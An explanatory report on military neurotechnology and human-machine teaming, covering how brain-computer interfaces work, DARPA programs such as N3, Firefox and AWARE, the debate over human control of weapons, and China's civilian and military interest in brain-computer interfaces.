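# Military neurotechnology and human-machine teaming: state programs, human control and the arms race

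## What are military neurotechnology and human-machine teaming?

Neurotechnology means tools that record, stimulate or connect to the brain or the rest of the nervous system. It is still used mainly in medicine. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with implanted electrodes, and researchers have enabled paralysed people to type or move a robotic arm. Armed forces have paid for some of this work since the 1970s. They want treatments for wounded soldiers, and some also hope to make healthy soldiers more alert, quicker to learn or able to steer machines without their hands.

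In human-machine teaming, people and partly autonomous machines divide a task and adjust to each other, as when a pilot directs uncrewed aircraft that largely fly themselves. This is separate from neurotechnology and requires no contact with the brain, since the person can use a screen, a radio and a joystick. Some military planners, however, see a brain link as a faster connection between the person and the machines. Armed forces are already building human-machine units, but military neurotechnology is still almost entirely confined to the laboratory.

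### From neuron to command

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain activity into commands for a device, sends signals into the brain, or both. For example, a person wearing a cap of electrodes can move a cursor upwards by imagining a movement of the right hand. Scholl, Bar-Kochba and colleagues (2021), in *Optical Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Development*, divide BCIs that record brain activity into a sensor, a signal-processing module that extracts usable features, and an application that carries out the task.

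Neurons communicate through small electrical charges. An electrode on the scalp cannot detect a single neuron, but when many neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are active in sync, their fields add up to a measurable voltage. Electroencephalography (EEG) records that voltage from the scalp. At rest, the part of the cortex that controls movement produces a rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second, called the mu rhythm. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026), a review for clinicians, reports that this rhythm weakens on the side of the brain opposite the moving limb, starting about two seconds before the movement. Imagining the movement produces a similar change, so a person who cannot move at all can still generate the signal.

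The computer first filters out the voltages that blinks and head movements add to the recording. It then calculates a feature, in this case the strength of the mu rhythm over the left side of the head. A decoder fitted to earlier recordings from the same person classifies the feature as "imagined movement" or "rest". The computer translates that result into a command, and the cursor rises. The user sees it rise and adjusts their mental effort, which completes the feedback loop. Researchers had used this method to move a cursor up and down by 1991.

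The decoder detects a physical change that the user produces on purpose, and it can distinguish only a small set of these changes. No part of this process reads thoughts in the ordinary sense. Other systems use the brain's response to a display. If several symbols flicker at different rates, the visual cortex produces a rhythm that matches the flicker of the symbol the user is attending to, and the computer can infer the choice.

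Both examples are active BCIs, in which the user deliberately controls a device. A passive BCI monitors states such as attention, stress or fatigue without any deliberate act by the user. *Innovations Dialogue 2025*, a summary of a conference held by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes active BCIs in particular as slow, noisy and inaccurate, and gives both kinds a role in human-machine teaming.

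### Outside the skull and inside it

The sensor is the weak point, mainly because of the skull. McCann, Pisano and Beltrachini (2019), in *Variation in Reported Human Head Tissue Electrical Conductivity Values*, pooled 56 papers and found an average brain-to-skull conductivity ratio of 50.4. Their separate averages for grey matter and skull imply a ratio about half as large, which gives an idea of how much such measurements vary. By either figure, the skull is a poor conductor between good ones. Currents from the brain spread through the fluid beneath the skull, pass weakly through the bone and spread again in the scalp, so each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many sources.

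Scalp EEG loses much of the detail in brain activity. *Comparison of non-invasive, scalp-recorded auditory steady-state responses*, a study of humans and monkeys, notes that scalp EEG detects activity when more than about 10 square centimetres of human cortex are active in synchrony. Electrodes on the brain's surface resolve areas of less than about 5 square millimetres, some 200 times smaller. The skull also damps fast oscillations. A better decoder can extract more information from the signal that reaches the scalp, but it cannot recover detail lost on the way. EEG does preserve timing to within milliseconds.

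Optical methods avoid the electrical problem, but tissue scatters light heavily. In functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), a cap shines near-infrared light into the head and measures how much comes back at different wavelengths. Active brain tissue draws in oxygenated blood, which absorbs the light differently from blood without oxygen. Because of the scattering, the method reaches only the outer few centimetres, and Scholl and colleagues put its best resolution at about one cubic centimetre. The blood response also peaks three to five seconds after the neurons fire, a physiological delay that faster sensors cannot remove. Still, *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, a 2026 review, rates the technique well above EEG for locating activity and tolerating movement.

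Scholl and colleagues have also worked on detecting a "fast optical signal", a tiny change in how tissue scatters light when neurons fire. Measuring it would give good information about both when and where neurons fire. When they wrote, researchers still disagreed about which biological process causes the signal, and the team had not yet tested its system on people.

Implants give the best signal, but they require surgery. Jain and colleagues cite a signal-to-noise ratio about 100 times that of scalp EEG, and electrodes that penetrate the cortex can record single neurons.

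| Method | Precision | Speed | Portability | Medical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp EEG | About 10 cm² of synchronised cortex | Milliseconds | Portable and cheap | No surgery |
| Optical (fNIRS) | About 1 cm³ at best | Signal peaks after 3–5 seconds | Portable, though advanced versions still need a laboratory | No surgery |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface | Under about 5 mm² | Milliseconds | Portable once implanted | Bleeding, infection |
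| Electrodes in the cortex | Single neurons | Milliseconds | Portable once implanted; some have a connector through the skin | Bleeding, infection, seizure, tissue damage |

The longest safety record comes from BrainGate, a US trial of electrodes in the cortex. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reports that the trial's 14 participants had 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, over 12,203 participant-days from 2004 to 2021. About half of the events were skin problems around the incision or the connector, and no participant had a deep infection from the device that required a hospital stay. A less invasive design places the electrodes in a vein of the brain. In a trial of this design in four people, scans at twelve months showed no blocked vessel, but the participants took anti-clotting drugs throughout.

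These results are encouraging for patients but provide little basis for other uses. The review counts only 67 people in long-term implant trials between 1998 and 2023. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (2023) reports that all 14 BrainGate participants had weakness or paralysis in all four limbs. The operation offered them a way to regain a lost ability, which a healthy soldier does not need. Scholl and colleagues call penetrating implants "fundamentally incompatible" with use by able-bodied troops. Their laboratory develops the optical alternative, so it has a stake in that judgment, but the judgment is consistent with *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), an assessment by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, which reports that the risks of brain surgery limit implant trials to people with severe disabilities.

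### Changing brain activity

Neuromodulation means changing nerve activity with electricity, magnetism, ultrasound, light or drugs. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to a chosen region. Transcranial methods send a weak current, magnetic pulses or focused ultrasound through the skull from outside. Stimulating the vagus nerve, which runs between the brain and the organs of the chest and abdomen, influences the brain indirectly. Optogenetics uses light to switch cells on or off, which requires genetically modifying them first.

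The trade-off between precision and invasiveness also applies here. *Perspectives on Optimized Transcranial Electrical Stimulation Based on Spatial Electric Field Modeling* (2024) describes the skull as an electrical shield between the inside and outside of the head, so current applied to the scalp meets the same barrier as signals from the brain. Implanted electrodes bypass it. Xing and colleagues cite a study in which five people received more than 170 million pulses in the cortex over two to ten years. The investigators recorded 53 brief sensations that outlasted the stimulation, none painful. They worked in monitored sessions with preset limits, so the study provides little evidence about a device that runs all day.

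Any of these techniques can be used for restoration or enhancement. Restoration returns a function lost to injury or disease. Cognitive enhancement raises a healthy person's alertness, memory, learning or judgment above its usual level. Jain and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 11 studies with 329 stroke patients, in which training with an EEG-based BCI improved arm movement more than the control treatment did. This evidence of restoration gives no reason to expect that the same training would improve a healthy arm. A healthy person also has less to gain from accepting a side effect.

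Therapy and enhancement are hard to separate in practice. A method that alters the brain circuits for fear and memory may help a veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder, and the military may then want to know how it would affect a recruit in training. UNIDIR says that military research has often begun with therapy, partly because of ethical constraints and partly because soldiers and veterans have so many injuries.

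### Teams and loops

"Team" is a contested word for people working with machines. The US National Academies define a team by the interdependence of its members and do not require all of them to be human. GCSP's *What why and when*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, objects that the word usually refers to people who share a goal and feel solidarity. This objection to the word is fair, and it usefully warns against assuming that a machine will behave like a comrade, but people and machines do divide work between them. Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023) extends the term to software without a physical body, including decision-support systems, which propose targets, routes or plans for a person to accept or reject.

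Where weapons are involved, the usual shorthand places the human in, on or out of "the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the labels through Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons:

- *In the loop*: the weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch.
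- *On the loop*: the weapon can select and engage targets, while an operator monitors it and can halt the engagement.
- *Out of the loop*: once activated, the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

The labels describe the operator's role in choosing and attacking a target, not the weapon's technical sophistication, so a very advanced missile can fall under the first. They also do not show whether the operator has enough time and information to make a real decision. US policy permits weapons of all three kinds, as long as commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service notes that this does not require manual control of the weapon.

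### Why militaries connect the two

In the UNIDIR primer *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) trace the connection between neurotechnology and human-machine teaming to information overload. Drones, satellites and ground sensors produce more data than staffs can absorb, and commanders want to act on it faster. Each soldier's workload rises, and armed forces turn to AI to sort the data and coordinate the growing number of systems. People then have to keep up with systems that operate at machine speed, and some writers have concluded that humans are now the least efficient part of the team. Neurotechnology is one possible remedy because it might detect overload, sharpen attention or transmit a person's decisions to a machine more directly.

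There are ways to reduce soldiers' cognitive burden without a brain link. The US Army planned to field its first human-machine platoon, with ground and air robots, in fiscal year 2027, partly for this purpose, according to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), from NATO's command-and-control centre (C2COE), lists training, trust, system literacy and cultural change as the conditions for good teaming, and a brain link supplies none of them. Mantellassi and Madziwa also warn that faster exchange between brain and machine could leave less time for human thought and give the algorithm more weight.

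UNIDIR gives two reasons for military interest besides overload. Armed forces do not want to fall behind the rapid progress of civilian neurotechnology, and they fear that a rival will develop military neurotechnology first.

### A pilot and four uncrewed aircraft

In a hypothetical mission, a pilot flies one aircraft and directs four uncrewed ones. Nobody can fly five aircraft by hand, so the uncrewed ones need enough autonomy to hold course, avoid obstacles, search the area the pilot has assigned and report possible targets. The pilot's control over attacks can change during a single flight. If the pilot selects the target, the pilot is in the loop. If an aircraft selects it and the pilot can call off the attack, the pilot is on the loop. If the radio link fails and the aircraft goes on to select and attack a target by itself, the pilot is out of the loop.

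Workload sensing would help when all four aircraft report at once. Electrodes in the helmet would record EEG, and a passive BCI would use it to estimate whether the pilot was overloaded or tiring. The system could then hold back minor messages or pass a task to another operator. Head and eye movements would disturb the EEG recording. An optical sensor would cope better with movement, but the blood signal it measures takes about four seconds to peak, and an aircraft travelling at 250 metres a second covers about a kilometre in that time. This delay may be acceptable for tracking fatigue over an hour, but it is too long for steering.

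If the estimate showed attention slipping, the same helmet could stimulate the brain by passing a weak current through the scalp. Brain commands would replace a button or a spoken order. For example, the pilot might attend to one of four flickering symbols, and the corresponding aircraft would turn to investigate. GAO describes a similar idea under study at the Defense Department, in which fighter pilots fly with their hands and run the radar through a BCI. It notes that pilots would have to split their attention between the two tasks, and that controls based on voice, gesture or muscle signals are more likely to enhance human capabilities in the near term.

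Autonomy is the closest of these elements to operational service. UNIDIR's speakers thought the most realistic early uses of military neurotechnology were in controlled settings such as rehabilitation, recruitment and training, and that special operations forces would likely be the first to adopt anything operational. The institute concluded in 2026 that military efforts remain "largely confined to laboratory research, experimentation and limited testing". This conclusion rests on the judgment of invited experts, not an inspection of programs, so it could miss classified work.

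## What has the United States funded, and what has it got for the money?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, is the main American funder of military neurotechnology and has spent more than a billion dollars on it. Patients with paralysis, epilepsy and other conditions have benefited in experiments. As far as is publicly known, no healthy soldier has received a brain-computer interface from this work.

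The broadest count is Codon's *DARPA Neurotechnology*, a survey that two writers compiled in about 2023 from papers and old program pages, because DARPA does not maintain a full list. They found at least 40 programs over 24 years, many with budgets of $50 million to $100 million. They give only a rough total for the grants, "billions" in one passage and more than a billion dollars in another. Both writers admire the research and one works in neurotechnology, but they judged that "basically none" of the projects had become a widely used technology for troops or veterans.

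### From a cursor in a maze to an artificial arm

In 1973 Jacques Vidal, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed that the brain's electrical signals could control artificial limbs or spaceships. A year later DARPA funded its first program on the idea, called biocybernetics, with teams at UCLA, Harvard, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. Participants used EEG signals to move a cursor around a maze, according to BioSpace's *DARPA Wants To Chat With 1 Million Neurons Through Brain-Computer Interface Program*. The program also produced a "silent, fast typewriter", although it picked up its signals from muscles.

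According to Codon, DARPA's interest then faded for about two decades, until a 1999 program brought together specialists in biology, information technology and microsystems. One group decoded the brain signals of three monkeys well enough to position a cursor while the animals kept still. Another showed that a handful of neurons in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement, supply enough information to move a cursor. This mattered for implants because a small patch of electrodes can record only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons.

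Around 2004, DARPA began its Human Assisted Neuro Devices program, which aimed to give amputees brain-controlled prostheses. The program received at least $150 million, probably the largest budget of any DARPA neurotechnology program, according to Codon. Revolutionizing Prosthetics followed in 2006 with a similar aim. Patients with electrodes in the cortex controlled an artificial arm and hand and felt touch through them, according to Scholl and colleagues. By 2016, one volunteer could identify most of the fingers on the artificial hand when a researcher pressed them.

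Another volunteer with a brain implant piloted a simulated aircraft. The computer decoded commands as it had for the arm, but sent them to the simulator. The flight showed that a person can steer a vehicle through an implant, though only after brain surgery.

### Depression, hearing and sight

In October 2013 DARPA promised $70 million over five years for SUBNETS, short for Systems-Based Neurotechnology and Understanding for the Treatment of Neuropsychological Illnesses. Akst's *DARPA Supports Brain Treatment* reported that more than 100,000 patients had by then received deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and other disorders. Their doctors could not measure precisely what was happening in the brain. DARPA therefore wanted better stimulation techniques and better biomarkers, which are measurable signs of whether the stimulation is working.

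DARPA's psychiatric research relied on people with epilepsy or Parkinson's disease who already had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons, so they didn't need an operation purely for research, Defense Media Network reports. According to Codon, DARPA-funded scientists relieved depression in a study of 25 people with epilepsy by stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Because all of them were patients, the study is evidence that stimulation can restore function, not that it can enhance healthy people.

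The stated aims of the next large program, Neural Engineering System Design (NESD), were also medical. *DARPA Is Spending $65 Million to Fund Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Mukherjee, 2017) lists six recipients: Brown University, Columbia University, the University of California, Berkeley, the John B. Pierce Laboratory, the Seeing and Hearing Foundation, and the company Paradromics. DARPA wanted an interface that could communicate with more than a million of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons at once, as a step towards restoring sight, hearing and speech.

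NESD's clearest legacy may be commercial. Codon lists Paradromics among the firms building implants for conditions such as paralysis, and cites an expert estimate that half of US companies working on invasive neural interfaces have received DARPA funding, directly or indirectly.

They also explain why so few of these projects reach patients outside a trial. Dong Song, who worked on a memory implant under DARPA's Restoring Active Memory program (RAM), told them that the agency withdraws once a technology matures. Song's group had used electrodes that surgeons remove after two weeks, so a permanent product would have needed new hardware. Few people have conditions that justify an implant, so companies struggle to recover the cost of developing one.

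### N3: an interface without surgery

The Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology program, or N3, was meant for different users. DARPA's *Nonsurgical Neural Interfaces Could Significantly Expand Use of Neurotechnology* (2018) announced a search for high-resolution interfaces for "able-bodied Service members". Al Emondi, who managed the program, argued that drones, AI and cyber operations could make conflicts move too fast for people using current technology, and that a brain link would let commanders "remain meaningfully involved". DARPA's suggested uses included controlling drone swarms and defending computer networks.

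DARPA's N3 program called for a portable device that could read from and write to 16 independent channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue in 50 milliseconds. A channel is a separate stream of signals to or from one spot, in this case about one cubic millimetre of tissue. Optical measurement of blood flow can at best resolve a volume a thousand times larger, and its signal takes 60 to 100 times as long to peak as N3's time limit allowed. DARPA wanted the precision of an implant from outside the skull within four years. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program* quotes one of the lead researchers, Krishnan Thyagarajan of the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), calling this "an aggressive timeline".

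DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) named the six teams and described their plans:

| Team | Planned method of reading | Planned method of writing | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battelle | Tiny particles near neurons turn electrical signals into magnetic ones, which an external device records | The same particles turn magnetic signals into electrical ones | Minutely invasive |
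| Carnegie Mellon | Ultrasound guides light into and out of the brain | Electric fields interfere to stimulate a small area | Non-invasive |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) | Laser light measures small changes in neural tissue | None described | Non-invasive |
| PARC | None described | Ultrasound and magnetic fields together generate local currents | Non-invasive |
| Rice | Scattered light reveals neural activity | A genetic method makes neurons sensitive to magnetic fields | Minutely invasive |
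| Teledyne | Miniature sensors detect the magnetic fields that accompany neural activity | Focused ultrasound | Non-invasive |

All the teams looked for different signals, or different ways of carrying a signal through the skull, rather than planning to read the scalp voltages that EEG records.

DARPA also let "nonsurgical" teams on the minutely invasive track deliver particles to the brain temporarily, as long as they did so without an operation. For a healthy user, particles and altered neurons raise safety questions that a removable headset does not, such as how completely the body clears the particles and whether the genetic change can be reversed.

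Codon puts the program's budget at $125 million or more. Carnegie Mellon received $19.48 million and Rice later reported $8 million in follow-up funding, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Pentagon’s Alleged “Mind Control” Program*. Magnetics Magazine's *Magnetism Plays Key Roles in DARPA Research to Develop Brain-Machine Interface* (2021) reported that all six teams received money for a second phase.

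### How light can detect a firing neuron

The Johns Hopkins work deserves a closer look because DARPA's plans for 2026 rest on the same kind of optics. When neurons fire, the surrounding tissue moves by tens of nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. The laboratory built a digital holographic imaging system to detect that movement. It works in five steps:

1. A laser illuminates the tissue. Most of the returning light has bounced around so often that it cannot form an image. A small share has scattered little or not at all, and the system depends on that share.
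2. The system mixes the returning light with a reference beam from the same laser. The two sets of waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel out in others, and a camera records the resulting pattern, called a hologram.
3. A computer uses the hologram to calculate the strength of the returning light and its phase, which is the point in the wave's cycle at which it arrived.
4. Any movement of the tissue changes the phase. If the tissue moves 20 nanometres towards the laser, the light's round trip becomes 40 nanometres shorter. For light with a wavelength of 1,310 nanometres, that is about 3 per cent of a cycle.
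5. The computer compares successive images to find how fast each point is moving. The researchers then have to separate the neural signal from movements caused by the heartbeat, breathing and blood flow.

According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Operating at the Speed of Thought*, the delay is comparable to an implant's because the movement occurs as neurons fire.

David Blodgett, who led the project, divided the problem into finding a signal that showed where and when neurons were active, and then recording it through a person's scalp and skull. The team's 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports* addressed the first part. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface*, the researchers spent several years testing whether the movement they measured coincided with the firing of neurons.

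In a related study, *Label-Free Functional Imaging of Vagus Nerve Stimulation-Evoked Potentials at the Cortical Surface*, the laboratory's system shone its laser directly onto exposed cortex, which is much easier than measuring through the skull. Scholl and colleagues had warned in 2021 of two difficulties in moving from rodents to people. The neural signal might differ between species, and the system would have to make nanometre-scale measurements through bone.

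These results fall well short of the laboratory's original plan. In 2019 it planned for people to control a prosthetic limb, then a swarm of drones, and finally to use the interface in a real cyber-defence scenario. Its announcement of the 2024 paper describes a new signal that future devices might use, but reports none of those demonstrations.

### Firefox and the distance still to go

DARPA now reports progress on the second challenge. Its *Proposer Day* (2026), a notice for prospective contractors, describes a non-invasive optical system "capable of recording neural signals at cortical depth in humans". According to a longer notice, *Firefox Proposers Day* (2026), the system measures the motion of a small population of neurons through an optical fibre placed on the scalp.

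If the result holds up, it is an advance on N3's published optical work. The notices do not give the number of participants, the rates of missed signals and false detections, or the name of the laboratory responsible. The new system uses 1,310-nanometre light, and the laser component in the vagus nerve study has "1310" in its model number. This suggests a connection with the Johns Hopkins research but does not prove one.

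Firefox is a planned 36-month program to expand this system. DARPA says on the program's page that current experimental models have only one sensor channel. The agency's original aim, as quoted in The Sociable's *DARPA ‘Firefox’ to advance brain-computer interface speed, scale & performance* (2026), was to prove a path to 100 channels.

| | N3 target | Experimental optical systems in 2026 | Original Firefox aim |
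|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 16 | 1 | 100 |
| Direction | Read and write | Read | Read |
| Spatial precision | 16 channels in 16 mm³ | A small population of neurons | 50 micrometres |
| Timing | 50 milliseconds | Not stated | 100 microseconds |

A cube with 50-micrometre sides has one eight-thousandth of the volume that N3 allowed for each channel. DARPA's amended notice drops the figure of 100 and refers to a "high-channel" interface with single-neuron resolution. Blodgett was more cautious in 2019, saying that non-invasive techniques "may never achieve single neuron detection".

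The program addresses two engineering problems. The first is coverage, since a fixed beam observes only one spot. Contractors are to build scanners that sweep the beam across a volume of tissue, perhaps with microscopic moving parts or rotating prisms. The second is the amount of data. If one beam had to visit 100 spots every 100 microseconds, it would have one microsecond for each. DARPA says the resulting data would overwhelm ordinary digital computers, so it wants analog hardware that processes the signal, possibly as light, before it is digitized.

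The program's contractors will deliver components, software models and prototypes for an independent partner to test, so even complete success would not give soldiers a working headset. DARPA does not expect the contractors to experiment on animals or people, and they do not need experience in neuroscience. The program covers only reading from the brain, whereas N3 also sought to write to it.

### Did N3 succeed and go secret?

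A popular 2026 story, Geo News' *Pentagon's 'mind control' program EXPOSED*, describes N3 as a secret project that disappeared from reports in 2023, just as it reached human tests. The article leaves open whether US forces have already used the N3 device in operations.

DARPA announced N3 in 2018, published its target and named the lead scientists, so the program was never secret. The Johns Hopkins team published N3 research in a scientific journal in 2024, after the program had supposedly disappeared. Modern Diplomacy also objects to the phrase "mind control", because a device that decodes a command the user intends to give does not take over the user's thoughts.

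N3's work was due to finish around the spring of 2023, which explains the timing of DARPA's silence. DARPA announced the teams in May 2019, and Geo News reported that the program had one phase of 12 months and two of 18, for a total of four years. Silence after a program's scheduled end is normal for the agency. Codon complained that DARPA does not update its project pages, and the agency told Codon that it was too busy to curate its website.

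DARPA's page for N3 carries the notice "This program is now complete", which does not show whether any team met the target.

The human tests are the most plausible part of the story. Geo News quotes an update saying that a team "has initiated testing on human subjects", but it identifies neither the team nor the document. DARPA had planned human trials for the last phase, and its 2026 notices describe recordings from people. But a team can begin such tests without having a device that works well enough to control anything.

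Firefox is the strongest evidence that N3 did not secretly succeed. If N3 had produced a 16-channel wearable device, DARPA would have little reason to invite companies and universities to an unclassified meeting about moving beyond one optical channel. The single-channel figure applies only to optical systems, so by itself it does not show how far the magnetic and ultrasound teams got. However, DARPA also says on its Firefox page that reading single neurons in real time still requires surgically implanted electrodes, and that current non-invasive methods lack precision. A classified project could exist without leaving any public trace, but the available evidence suggests that N3 advanced at least one promising method and missed its target.

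### Tired soldiers and injured brains

Other current programs try to change how the brain works without connecting it to a machine. One of them, Alert WARfighter Enablement (AWARE), deals with lack of sleep. US military doctors can already prescribe the stimulant dextroamphetamine for long missions. According to DARPA's *AWARE*, the drug improves alertness and cognitive performance but can harm mood, carries a risk of addiction and may stay in the blood long enough to disturb later sleep.

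The program's solicitation, reproduced by the contract-tracking site HigherGov, calls for a version of the drug that is inactive in the dark and becomes active under near-infrared light from a wearable device. In principle, the drug would act only in the chosen brain circuits and would stop when the device was switched off, allowing the soldier to sleep. Circuits deep in the brain would be hard to target because brain tissue scatters light.

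AWARE was still at an early stage in June 2025, when the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research hosted its six-month review (Gonzalez, 2025, *WRAIR hosts review of DARPA’s Alert WARfighter Enablement program*). The program is also hard to classify as either restoration or enhancement. Its users would be healthy, but it aims to restore alertness lost through lack of sleep, not to raise it above their normal level.

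SHINE, or Selective Harnessing of Intrinsic Neuroplasticity Engineering, is newer still. Neuroplasticity is the brain's ability to rewire itself, which helps people recover from injury. Existing drugs and stimulation methods tend to affect large areas of the brain, including healthy circuits. DARPA's *SHINE* describes a search for non-invasive methods that target only the damaged circuits.

DARPA (2026) published the call for proposals for SHINE on 28 August, with a deadline of 9 October, so the program has had no time to produce results. Its stated purpose is medical, but the program page also mentions the potential for "selective augmentation", which would extend the method from repair to enhancement. DARPA had already pursued enhancement in Targeted Neuroplasticity Training (TNT), a program intended to speed up learning.

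Several smaller efforts concern stress and fatigue. According to The Sociable, CoasterChase aims to reduce stress with a swallowed device that stimulates neurons in the small intestine. In a topic for small businesses, *Engineering Sleep for Cognitive Performance*, DARPA seeks a wearable system that detects deep sleep and delivers precisely timed stimuli to make that sleep more restorative.

The Army and Air Force have worked on monitoring, which is closer to human-machine teaming. Researchers at the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory want to use physiological data to predict when a pilot's performance is about to decline, according to the Army's *USAARL researchers help aviators fight fatigue*. A system could then warn the pilot or trigger automation that adapts to the pilot's condition. The Air Force has studied brain monitoring with the company Neurable.

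### What the budget shows

The US defence budget has no single line for neurotechnology. The closest DARPA line is probably "Warfighting Performance", for which the agency requested $278.1 million in fiscal year 2026, according to HigherGov's *Warfighting Performance*. That money also covers biologically based materials, other biomedical technology and supporting infrastructure, so only part of it is for neurotechnology.

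HigherGov's *Biomedical Technology* shows a request of zero for this older budget line in the same year. The zero probably reflects a transfer rather than the end of a program, because the Warfighting Performance request combines work from several earlier lines.

Even a full breakdown of Warfighting Performance might not show DARPA's total spending on neurotechnology, because more than one office funds this research. The Biological Technologies Office runs Firefox and AWARE, and the Defense Sciences Office issued the call for SHINE. Codon estimated that about 3 per cent of DARPA's projects since 2010 had involved neurotechnology, but the share of spending could differ because a single large program can cost as much as several small ones.

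## What is China building, and how much of it is military?

China is building a large civilian industry for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), mostly for patients, and its armed forces study the same technology in their own universities and medical institutes. By early December 2026, about 120 people in China had lived with an implanted BCI for more than a month. Chinese military authors write at length about joining brains to machines, and military laboratories have used EEG to steer robots. There is no public evidence that any Chinese military unit uses a BCI in service.

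### Plans and money

The China Brain Project is China's national brain research program, planned for 2016 to 2030. *Minds at War* (Kania, 2020), a study of the Chinese military's interest in brain science, dates the project's launch to 2016 and says it might eventually receive billions in funding. The project's lead designer described "two wings", one for brain science and one for the overlap between brain science and AI. *Mind-machine tech leaps from lab to life, powering up future industry* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) dates the launch to 2021 and names brain-computer interfaces as a central line of research. The 2016 date probably refers to the plan, and the 2021 date to the start of the main work.

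In July 2025 seven Chinese government bodies issued an industrial policy for BCIs. They included the planning commission, the health and education ministries and the medical-device regulator, but not the defence ministry. The policy, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) published under the title *Implementation Opinions*, calls for China to achieve breakthroughs in key BCI technologies, bring electrodes, chips and complete devices to "internationally advanced levels", and establish two or three industrial clusters, all by 2027. It also calls for two or three globally influential companies by 2030.

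China's legislature approved the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 on 12 March 2026. The plan sets priorities for ministries and local governments. China Daily (2026) reported that it lists BCIs as a "future industry", alongside quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, embodied AI and 6G.

Private investment in China's brain-computer interface (BCI) companies has grown quickly. Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026) reports that they raised 9.5 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in 2026 up to 14 September, nearly four times the total for all of 2025. That is far more than the 5.58 billion yuan that the domestic market will be worth in 2027, according to a consultancy's forecast cited in Dawn's *Expert hopes China will embrace brain-computer tech in 3-5 years* (2026). The state also subsidises start-ups,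 but no national total for those subsidies is public, so nobody outside the government can say what share of the spending has a military purpose.

### Implants for patients

China's medical-device regulator approved the Neural Electronic Opportunity (NEO) implant on 13 March 2026, the day after the legislature adopted the plan. Chinese officials describe it as the first invasive BCI approved for sale anywhere. It is for people aged 18 to 60 whose neck injuries have paralysed all four limbs and left them unable to grasp. China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026) reports that the electrodes sit outside the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, so they do not pierce brain tissue. A computer decodes the patient's intention to grasp, and an air-driven glove closes the hand.

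Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that all 32 patients in the main trial grasped better with the system. China Daily gives the number of participants as 36, but a later result fits 32. Twelve months after surgery, 81.3 per cent of participants had significantly better use of the arm and hand without any external aid, which matches 26 patients out of 32 but no whole number out of 36. Training may explain some of the improvement, since one patient trained for at least six hours a day.

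Surgeons had performed 14 commercial NEO implantations by 5 December. The first recipient told Yicai that he can now pick up objects and pour water with the glove, but would like a lighter one and finer control of his fingers.

A second implant followed in October, for children whose inner ear or auditory nerve did not develop, so they cannot benefit from an ordinary cochlear implant. Its 16 electrodes rest on the brainstem and stimulate the hearing pathway directly. Wang's (2026) report in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, *中国首个植入式听觉神经接口产品正式获批*, gives an overall success rate of 96.67 per cent a year after doctors switched the device on.

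| Device | Purpose | Status in late 2026 | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | Grasping after a neck injury | Approved in March | 81.3% improved without aids at 12 months |
| Auditory brainstem implant | Hearing without a working auditory nerve | Approved in October | 96.67% success at 12 months |
| Beinao-1 | Movement after spinal injury or stroke | Trial recruitment complete, application planned for 2027 | More than 44 implants, the longest over 20 months |
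| NeuroXess implant | Hand movement | In fast-track review since July | Company plans trials at several hospitals |

The Beinao-1 figures come from *China's Brain-Computer Interface Ambitions Meet the Test of Reality* (China Economic Net, 2026), and the NeuroXess figures from *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026). Beinao-1's developers also report more than 170,000 hours of safe operation. Across 44 patients, that averages about five months each, which is too short to show how the implants will age.

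American and Chinese observers judge this progress differently. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026) argued in September that the global landscape was "shifting fast in China’s favor". Axios' *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* (2026) reported that the commission's analysts thought the consequences could extend to US military capabilities. The same month, Semafor's *China ramps up brain computer interface push* (2026) reported that a leading state-backed Chinese firm put itself "about three years" behind the American company Neuralink.

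Minmin Luo, who directs the institute that helped develop Beinao-1, was blunter still at a conference in Beijing in November, asking "so what?" about patients now being able to move a cursor by thought. He said companies have to show that an implant lets patients do things that voice commands and eye-tracking do not. An implant for healthy soldiers would have to meet a higher standard.

### What military authors want from a brain link

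The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expects AI and autonomous systems to shape future combat, which PLA authors call "intelligentized warfare." Kania shows how this expectation, and the familiar worry about overloaded commanders, leads them to take an interest in the brain. Some want to automate tactical decisions and keep strategic ones under human control. Others want to improve the connection between the commander and the machine.

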